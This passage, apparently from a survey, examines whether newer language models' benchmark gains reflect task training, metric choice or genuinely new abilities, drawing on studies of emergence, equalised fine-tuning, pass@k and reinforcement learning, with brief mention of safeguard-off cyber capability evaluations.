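A = α × max(0, log C − c<sub>e</sub>) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is its compute. Accuracy stays at r, the level of random guessing, until log C reaches the threshold c<sub>e</sub>, and then rises in a straight line with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. The important number is θ, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

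They then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. These are the sizes of the gaps, in percentage points:

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without fine-tuning | 8.6 | 22.3 |
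| Both of those groups after further fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Fine-tuning helped the older models much more than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer models had already learned most of what the data could teach them. After fine-tuning, the older models led by half a point on MMLU. The newer models led by half a point when the researchers gave them an advantage by choosing the best learning rate for each.

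The last two rows of the table show how the researchers checked their method. They took only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each, which produced gaps slightly larger than those between the old and new models. The gaps disappeared when they then fine-tuned both the originals and the copies. They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by their compute and GSM8K accuracy. It was right 74% of the time with the older models in their original state and 53% of the time after fine-tuning, when guessing would give 50%.

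This is good evidence that task-like training can produce a gap of the observed size, but whether it produced the actual gap depends on some assumptions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state in Pearl's terms. A model's date can affect its accuracy directly or through the amount of task training, T, which nobody can observe. Fine-tuning every model is meant to work as an intervention, do(T = t), that gives them all the same amount. This works only if the benefit of task training levels off, the researchers fine-tuned the models enough to reach that level, and fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as mixing task data into pretraining.

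In that analysis, the direct effect of being newer was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. But the standard error for GSM8K was 3.2 points, so the true effect there could be several points in either direction.

### Multiple-choice format and contamination

Newer models might also have done better because they had memorized test questions. To investigate this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks: ARC, which has grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Testers usually score these by the "cloze" method, in which the prompt doesn't list the options and the model's answer is whichever option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The researchers also presented the same questions in the style of MMLU, listing all four options for the model to choose from.

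| Format | Gap on ARC | Gap on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Multiple choice | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models were better only at multiple choice. If they had memorized the answers, we would expect them to do better in both formats. In the reverse experiment, changing MMLU to the cloze format reduced the gap between newer and older models from 6.8 points to 0.8. Newer models apparently didn't know much more than older ones with the same compute, but they were better at answering multiple-choice questions.

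Something similar may have happened in *Causal Parrots*, where GPT-3 lost points partly by hedging. Training it on almost any set of yes-or-no questions might have fixed that, even if none were about causes.

The same fine-tuning narrowed the gap between older and newer models more on some benchmarks than on others. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks without adding any training data. The gap almost disappeared on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on MuSR, a test of reasoning. It fell from 2.5 points to 1.5 on BBH (another reasoning test), from 3.6 to 2.4 on MMLU Pro, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH.

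The researchers suspect that their training data didn't fit these tests well enough. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation, but it also shows a weakness of the method, because a gap that survives fine-tuning may reflect either a real difference in ability or just the wrong training data.

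### How task training moves the point of emergence

As released, the older models showed the usual pattern of emergence on MMLU, with accuracy rising above chance only beyond a certain amount of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how this pattern changed as they fine-tuned the models on more examples:

| Task examples | Compute at which MMLU accuracy starts to rise | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
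|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.95 |

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight-line fit against the logarithm of compute. With 64,000 examples, the threshold fell to less than a twentieth of its original level and the sudden rise became a nearly steady slope. GSM8K showed the same trend, although it took 320,000 examples to lower the threshold from 2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

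Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe emergence as gradually disappearing, but a compute threshold remains at 5.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. By their formula for compute, only the two smallest models in the study, Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, fall below it, so there is little data in that range. The results show more clearly that the point of emergence depends on training data as well as scale. A family of models can therefore seem to lack an ability at a given size when it mainly lacks training on the task. All the Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU, for example, but after fine-tuning they followed much the same curve as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

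### Whether the choice of metric creates emergence

The best-known alternative explanation for sudden jumps is all-or-nothing marking. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, presented it in 2023 with a simple model. Suppose the probability p that a model gets any one token right rises smoothly with size. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, then

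accuracy ≈ p<sup>L</sup>,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For an answer with five tokens, the two measures look very different:

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family multiplication and addition problems. As the models got larger, accuracy seemed to jump, but the number of wrong digits fell steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest models were slightly better than chance, so their apparent scores of zero had come partly from using too few questions.

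"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-bench abilities that other researchers had labeled emergent. More than 92% of them appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on some tasks, but these disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. The paper also produces apparent emergence in image-processing networks by using a suitably harsh metric.

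The arithmetic explanation doesn't apply directly to the questions in *Causal Parrots*, because "yes" is a very short answer. But a threshold can have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size, while the benchmark shows only whether the score has passed a threshold. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" to a true causal chain rises from 45% to 55%. If it always gives its more probable answer, it goes from wrong to right. If all the chain questions are about equally hard, it may go from wrong to right on most of them at once.

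However, a smoother metric doesn't always remove the jump. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found sharp improvements on MMLU with the Brier score, and on ARC and HellaSwag in multiple-choice form. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) similarly reports that performance on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark, began to improve once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the Brier score.

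*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects to the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify emergence in BIG-bench. The formula divides the total rise in performance by the typical step from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10. The result, 8.5, is below the cutoff for emergence, although the last step looks like an obvious jump.

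*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly and at the same time in small models. The paper presents these changes as a real reorganization that the choice of metric can't explain. But these measures describe word statistics, so they are weak evidence about whether an ability such as causal reasoning appears suddenly.

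Emergence is therefore sometimes an artifact of scoring, but probably not always. On MMLU, a better explanation is that models learn to handle multiple-choice questions at a certain scale, since the cloze format gave much smoother results even when the researchers measured accuracy. That is a real change in ability, but a much less impressive one than suddenly acquiring academic knowledge.

### Using fine-tuning to forecast emergence

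Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that fine-tuning makes abilities appear in weaker models, and they used this to predict when stronger models would show the same abilities without fine-tuning. They worked with saved versions of OpenLLaMA models from different stages of pretraining. They described a model's performance on a task as

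performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is its pretraining loss, B is roughly the level of guessing, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning on more examples raised E, so that models with a higher loss, which are weaker, could do the task. The relationship with the number of examples D followed the formula

E(D) = k × (log D)<sup>α</sup> + c.

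Snell and colleagues fitted k, α and c to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, almost all of which scored about the same as guessing without fine-tuning. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt to predict how models would score without fine-tuning. The predictions held for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on all four benchmarks. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked with models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear, while two other tests required about half.

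These results complicate the functional reading of the conjecture about GPT-4. If a GPT-3 fine-tuned on causal questions answered them as well as GPT-4 does, the reason could be that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on similar questions. But Snell and colleagues' results suggest that a fine-tuned weak model can do what a stronger model does with no special training. We might therefore expect the same resemblance from scale alone, so it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

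This method also could not have reliably predicted GPT-4's performance from GPT-3's, because GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute by SemiAnalysis's estimate, far beyond the fourfold range in which the method succeeded. Snell and colleagues tried a harder forecast for APPS, a programming benchmark on which all the Llama 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, but no Llama 2 model is large enough to check this.

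### Replication and criticism in 2026

Some of the same researchers extended the method to 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), fine-tuning 61 models separately for each one. They compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after.

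After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Models with more pretraining compute tended to score higher on this factor. Differences in task training may therefore explain much of the apparent variety in what models are good at. But none of the 24 benchmarks tests formal causal inference, and the largest models had only 14 billion parameters.

*Leaderboard Incentives* supports the method with a mathematical argument about competition between developers. It proves that this competition has no Nash equilibrium under current benchmarks, meaning that some developer could always gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

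Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, accept the idea of preparing models equally before comparing them but criticize the use of ordinary fine-tuning to do so. They fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, so the choice of data could determine which of two models seems better.

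Their own method uses reinforcement learning and needs only one example with a known answer. After training on that example, the model answers each benchmark question repeatedly and is rewarded for the answer it gives most often. It never sees the correct answers to these questions. Models trained on half of a benchmark did about as well on the other half, so they weren't just adapting to particular questions.

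Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and to versions that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points, but almost all of that lead disappeared after the same fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's output, stayed ahead. This shows that the method can preserve some differences between models, and it suggests that some kinds of fine-tuning teach more than familiarity with a task.

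The size of the reduction is less certain because the earlier scores came from the original papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones themselves. In one comparison on the competition problems, a Llama base model's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while its fine-tuned version's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may have held back models that reason at length.

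### What this implies about GPT-3 and GPT-4

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test GPT-3, GPT-4 or any causal benchmark. OpenAI has never released the weights of either model, and the study needed a known number of training tokens to estimate compute. Both models also predate the November 2023 split, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. The study therefore can't show that GPT-4 had more task training than GPT-3. But OpenAI included GSM8K training problems in GPT-4's pretraining, so at least one developer was using task training before it became common.

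The equal fine-tuning removed only the advantage of being newer, and models with more compute still did better afterwards. If the same held for causal questions, GPT-4 should stay ahead of GPT-3 after both had identical fine-tuning. That is an extrapolation, since GPT-4's estimated compute is more than 20 times that of any model in the study. More compute may also matter less on some causal tests. On Corr2Cause, the much smaller GPT-2 XL scored higher than GPT-3 after both had the same fine-tuning.

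Even a direct test on GPT-3 and GPT-4 would leave the cause of any remaining gap uncertain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could separate the effects of compute and date only because they had dozens of models, including older and newer ones with similar compute.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with identical fine-tuning

The closest experiment on OpenAI's own models is in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API with the same data and settings. It tested whether the models could infer a fact that no single training example stated. In one task, the examples gave only the distances between Paris, called "City 50337", and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. The researchers then asked what country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, without giving distances in the prompt or letting the model write out its reasoning.

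Three other tasks used the same approach. The models had to infer how biased a coin was from individual flips, the values of hidden variables from whether their sums were odd or even, and which two mathematical functions had produced a set of numbers. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks.

GPT-4 predicted distances more accurately than GPT-3.5 on new examples of the kind in the training data, with an average error of about 180 kilometers compared with 280. On the other three tasks, it was no better than GPT-3.5 at what it had been trained to do, but it was still better at answering different questions about the hidden facts, so its advantage there did not come simply from learning the training task better.

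Because both models had the same task data, the extra success must come from how OpenAI built or trained them beforehand, or from how its service fine-tunes them. The researchers chose the settings using only GPT-3.5, so the settings were unlikely to favor GPT-4. They suggest that the ability may improve with scale, but warn that confirming this would take a more careful experiment, because the two models' architectures and fine-tuning methods could differ.

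GPT-4 kept an advantage over the older model when both had the same task training, which is some evidence against treating it as an older model with more task training. This evidence bears only indirectly on *Causal Parrots*, because the older model was GPT-3.5, which was already much better than GPT-3 at telling cause from effect, and because working out that a city is Paris from a list of distances requires no causal knowledge.

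## Whether fine-tuning adds an ability or brings out an existing one

Calling GPT-4 a fine-tuned GPT-3 makes its gains less impressive only if fine-tuning can't give a model a new ability. Researchers have tested this assumption on open models, which they can examine before and after further training. They disagree, partly because they studied different tasks and amounts of training, and partly because they mean different things by "new".

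### What counts as bringing out an ability

Suppose a fine-tuned model solves a problem that its base model gets wrong on the first try. To find out whether the base model already had the ability, researchers put worked examples in its prompt, let it try many times, or train it very briefly. If it then succeeds, the fine-tuning probably brought out an existing ability.

Each of these checks can mislead, because worked examples can teach a simple rule, many attempts can include a lucky guess, and a few training steps may be enough to learn something easy. Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many examples, attempts or training steps are allowed. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts even a very bad model would eventually print a correct proof.

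### Emergence as learning from the prompt

GPT-3 passes the first check on the letter chains in *Causal Parrots*, because four worked examples were enough for a perfect score. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Sheng Lu and others tested GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon models on 22 tasks. Without worked examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks, one that relies on memory and one that tests grammar with nonsense words. Lu and others drew the more general conclusion that supposedly emergent abilities come from learning from examples in the prompt, and that instruction tuning improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

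This account fits GPT-3's results on the letter chains, but it doesn't explain where the ability to learn from a prompt comes from. It also doesn't easily explain GPT-4's results, since GPT-4 answered all the letter chains correctly without examples. The survey questions whether the findings apply to newer models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, because those models score much higher. High scores alone don't refute Lu and others, but both models also did well on Corr2Cause without worked examples. Their prompts did, however, list the steps of a method.

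### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Another approach is to look for the parts of a network that perform a task and see whether fine-tuning replaces them. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 7B and three fine-tuned versions. Each prompt described seven boxes and their contents, as in "The apple is in box F", and the model had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

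The researchers ran Llama on a prompt and on a scrambled version of it, then copied internal activity from the scrambled run into the normal one to see which changes made the right answer less likely. This led them to 72 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. They then disabled all the other heads in each model:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only Llama's 72 heads |
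|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The same attention heads accounted for most of every model's performance on the task, and they worked better after training on arithmetic. Copying their activity from the fine-tuned models into Llama also improved Llama's answers. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism without fundamentally changing it.

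The original heads account for only 7 of Goat's 16 points of improvement, and the other 9 depend on heads that Llama didn't need for the task. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat separately, they found larger circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. The training data had nothing to do with boxes, so there was little reason to expect a new method for tracking them. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of the task itself might change more.

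Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, reached a similar conclusion in a more controlled setting. They found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" that changes whether the model uses them. Capabilities that seemed lost returned after a few steps of further training. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior much more than its capabilities, at least for the tasks they studied.

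### Success in k attempts

The most influential evidence that training brings out existing abilities comes from letting models try repeatedly. The measure is called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts and a 99% chance in 256.

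Training can therefore make a model much better on the first attempt but worse over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its average success rate on the first attempt rises from 5% to 54%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 60%.

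Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, then tested it on other problems from the same collection and on MATH500, a separate test. The scores are in percent:

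| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubled the model's score on the first attempt, but the range of problems it could solve at all stayed about the same and then shrank. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the starting model missed.

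Because 256 attempts leave room for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, they found at least one valid solution. But validity can be hard to judge. One of the base model's solutions that they print as correct has the right formula but reaches the answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancel out. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 instead of 905.

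*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports an even clearer case of existing ability. A small Qwen model got 29 grade-school problems wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got them right after reinforcement learning. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of the sampled answers were correct. Even so, the paper attributes a modest part of the improvement from longer training to better reasoning.

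Yue and colleagues found a different result for distillation, which here means fine-tuning on solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. A distilled Qwen model beat its base model however many attempts the two models were given, and they concluded that distillation can teach new patterns of reasoning. Since distillation is a form of supervised fine-tuning, their paper is evidence against the general claim that fine-tuning never adds an ability.

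A base model's score over 256 attempts also doesn't mean it is as useful as the trained model, because a user who can't check the answers won't know which of the 256 to believe. Yue and colleagues use the measure to find the limits of what a model can do, and say it doesn't measure practical value. For someone who needs a reliable answer, going from 10% to 25% correct on the first attempt is a real improvement.

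### Reinforcement learning beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, and the way it scores attempts shows why. Many of these studies use a method called GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and the program scores each attempt i by

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

The reward r<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are correct, they score about 1.7 and the other six score about −0.6, so training makes the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so all the scores are set to 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

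Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to solve this by giving models a small number of worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts, and fine-tuned it on solutions to 20 of them. Then they applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, the score over 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had never solved, but failed to solve 38 that the base models had solved.

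In the same study, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a gain of about 14 points for Qwen3 8B and a loss of about 15 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the same kind of training can expand one model's abilities and narrow another's. It lowered the average by 0.5 points, which would seem to confirm what Yue and colleagues found if the models weren't examined separately.

Longer training may also help. ProRL, a 2025 study cited in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model misses even in many attempts. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would do this, though in their own experiment the score over 256 attempts kept falling as training continued.

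Abdulsalam and colleagues tested the question in an artificial setting where they knew all of the model's training data. They pretrained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", for example, the model can turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". They then rewarded it for reducing long strings to a target letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

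The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused them on other problems. Another copy, trained only to imitate its own successful attempts, stopped improving earlier and used many more invalid shortcuts.

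The token limit may make this result look stronger than it is. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time, so the training may have taught it a faster way to do something it could already do. But the shortcuts were new, since the pretraining data contained only single steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3 4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits.

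Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of this length, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not the score over 128 attempts. When they trained the models on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, the score over 128 attempts rose on those problems and on longer ones. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the improvement.

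Zhang and colleagues argue that Yue's group found no expansion of ability because it used mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining already covers well. They think reinforcement learning adds something new when the problems are just beyond what the model can reliably do. Pretraining also matters, since their models could learn to handle a new kind of story if simple examples of it made up about 1% of the pretraining data, but not if they made up only 0.1%.

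Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest instead that supervised fine-tuning causes the narrowing. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and found that reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model improved its scores over both 1 and 32 attempts. The score over 32 attempts fell only when supervised fine-tuning came first.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to show narrowing, since the base models in those experiments often caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts. The models also had very different pretraining. Bansal and colleagues found that adding mathematical text to pretraining increased the later benefit of reinforcement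 learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

### Combining known skills

A model may know all the steps of a solution but be unable to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual functions that transform strings, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combine two of them. The model could then solve combinations it had never seen, including some with more than two functions. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

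On their project's blog, Yuan and colleagues reply to the argument from repeated attempts. They say the gap between base and trained models closes only on tasks where the base model already does well when given many attempts. They also found that reinforcement learning on the individual functions alone didn't teach the model to combine them.

Other studies also suggest that models learn to combine skills only when the training problems require it. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills greatly improved those skills but often didn't help with problems that needed two of them. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. In *Composition-RL* (2026), by contrast, training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

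Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested how much preparation a model needs before it can learn to combine skills. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 52814 into 28145 and then into 58145. Qu gave small models different supervised training, then the same reinforcement learning on sequences of two to four operations. The table shows how often two of the models were right on the first attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

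| Supervised training | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% |

Qwen could perform both operations perfectly but never combined them, so reinforcement learning had no successes to build on. Adding just 100 examples that combined the operations was enough to provide some. Gemma improved without these examples, probably because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. After the 100 examples, reinforcement learning also raised Qwen's score over 64 attempts from 18% to 48%, so it did more than increase the frequency of successes that were already common.

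Qu argues that it makes no sense to ask in general whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities. If a model already produces full solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has the skills but can't combine them, it may need examples of combinations, and if it lacks a skill, it may first have to learn that skill from other data. These differences explain much of the disagreement, although Qu's tasks were very simple. It can be hard to tell which skills a model has. Some models that had learned one operation only from combined examples used it correctly in sequences but almost always failed when Qu asked for it alone.

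*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a less favorable result for reinforcement learning. On a task that the base model could not do at all, reinforcement learning preserved the ability to combine steps but did not create it. The ability came from earlier supervised fine-tuning, and it appeared only when the examples had no simpler solution that avoided combining steps.

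Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, likewise saw no new strategies appear during reinforcement learning. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or both. During reinforcement learning, a model taught only one method leveled off at about 60% or 50% accuracy on harder puzzles, depending on the method. A model taught both passed 95%, mainly because it learned which method to use for which puzzle.

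Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new skill. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw their model get better at chaining steps together, but they call this an improvement of an existing strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call learning to combine known functions a new skill. Both descriptions fit a model that can do each step before fine-tuning but the whole sequence only afterwards.

### From "fine-tuned" to "no new capacity"

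If a base model already succeeds with a few examples or a modest number of attempts, and the fine-tuning was brief, the fine-tuning probably added little. GPT-3's performance on the letter chains fits this description.

The same conclusion doesn't follow when the training supplies something the base model lacks, such as a skill, examples of how to combine skills, or a stronger model's solutions. Supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, usually teaches a model to predict the next token. A small transformer trained from scratch on causal chains learned to handle longer ones, so there is no obvious reason a pretrained model couldn't learn a causal rule from similar data.

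The word "fine-tuning" covers both cases. It can mean training on the 100 examples that taught Qwen to combine two operations, or on the more than 200,000 questions that Jin and colleagues used for Corr2Cause. Knowing the training method isn't enough to tell the cases apart either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a comparison by Sun and Wang of thousands of models on public leaderboards. Models with training after pretraining differed significantly from those without it, but fine-tuned, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained models did not differ significantly from one another. Averages over so many models could hide real differences, but the comparison doesn't support judging a model by the name of its last training stage.

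The most important check is hard to apply to GPT-3 and GPT-4 because most of the causal questions have yes-or-no answers, and even random guesses would almost always include a right one within ten attempts. Researchers would have to measure whether GPT-3 gave the right answer clearly more often than the wrong one, or ask it for reasoning they could verify.

Worked examples let GPT-3 catch up with GPT-4 on the chain questions that used letters, but not on those that used words. On the word questions, GPT-3 may have lacked an ability that GPT-4 had, or it may have needed a better prompt or some light fine-tuning. The results in *Causal Parrots* are consistent with either explanation.

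## How to read a capability score when models were trained differently

Whether GPT-3 lacked an ability or only needed a better prompt matters for some uses of a score and hardly at all for others. People read a score as an answer to at least three questions:

- What can this system do now?
- Will its skill carry over to new forms of the task?
- Will larger models do better still?

How a system learned a skill hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what it can do now. In 2026, OpenAI's security experts told its GPT-6 Astra model to break into a hardened, widely used browser and gave it no hints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, though on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The attack works equally well whether Astra learned the skill in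 pretraining or from practice on similar tasks.

A capability score depends on which version of the model was tested. The experts ran Astra without the safeguards that make the public version refuse to write such attacks, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The test should also be new to the model, or the score may show only what it can do on those particular items. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new simulated company network built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and nobody had published a route that a model could have memorized. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in all 12 runs with its safeguards off, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

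The source matters much more for transfer. After narrow training on Corr2Cause, GPT-3 Davinci did much worse when the questions used different letters for the variables. Evaluators can test transfer directly by altering the questions, but they can't try every alteration. If they know what the model trained on, they can guess which ones are likely to lower its score.

Differences in training matter most when predicting how larger models will score. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 on Corr2Cause. The smallest, Ada, reached an F1 of 79.9, and the largest, Davinci, reached 85.5. When the variables in the questions were renamed, they scored 41.6 and 47.0. Going from the smallest model to the largest therefore added less than 6 points on either version, while fine-tuning added almost 58 to Davinci's score on the original questions. Anyone who attributed Davinci's 85.5 to its size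 would greatly overestimate how a larger model would score without the same training.

This mistake is easy to make with released models. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar compared two DeepSeek-R1 models on Corr2Cause and took the difference in their scores as a sign of the impact of scale. The model with 70 billion parameters scored 48.6, and the one with 685 billion scored 64.6. The smaller model is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output, so the two differ in base model and training as well as size.

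### What researchers have measured for GPT-3 and GPT-4

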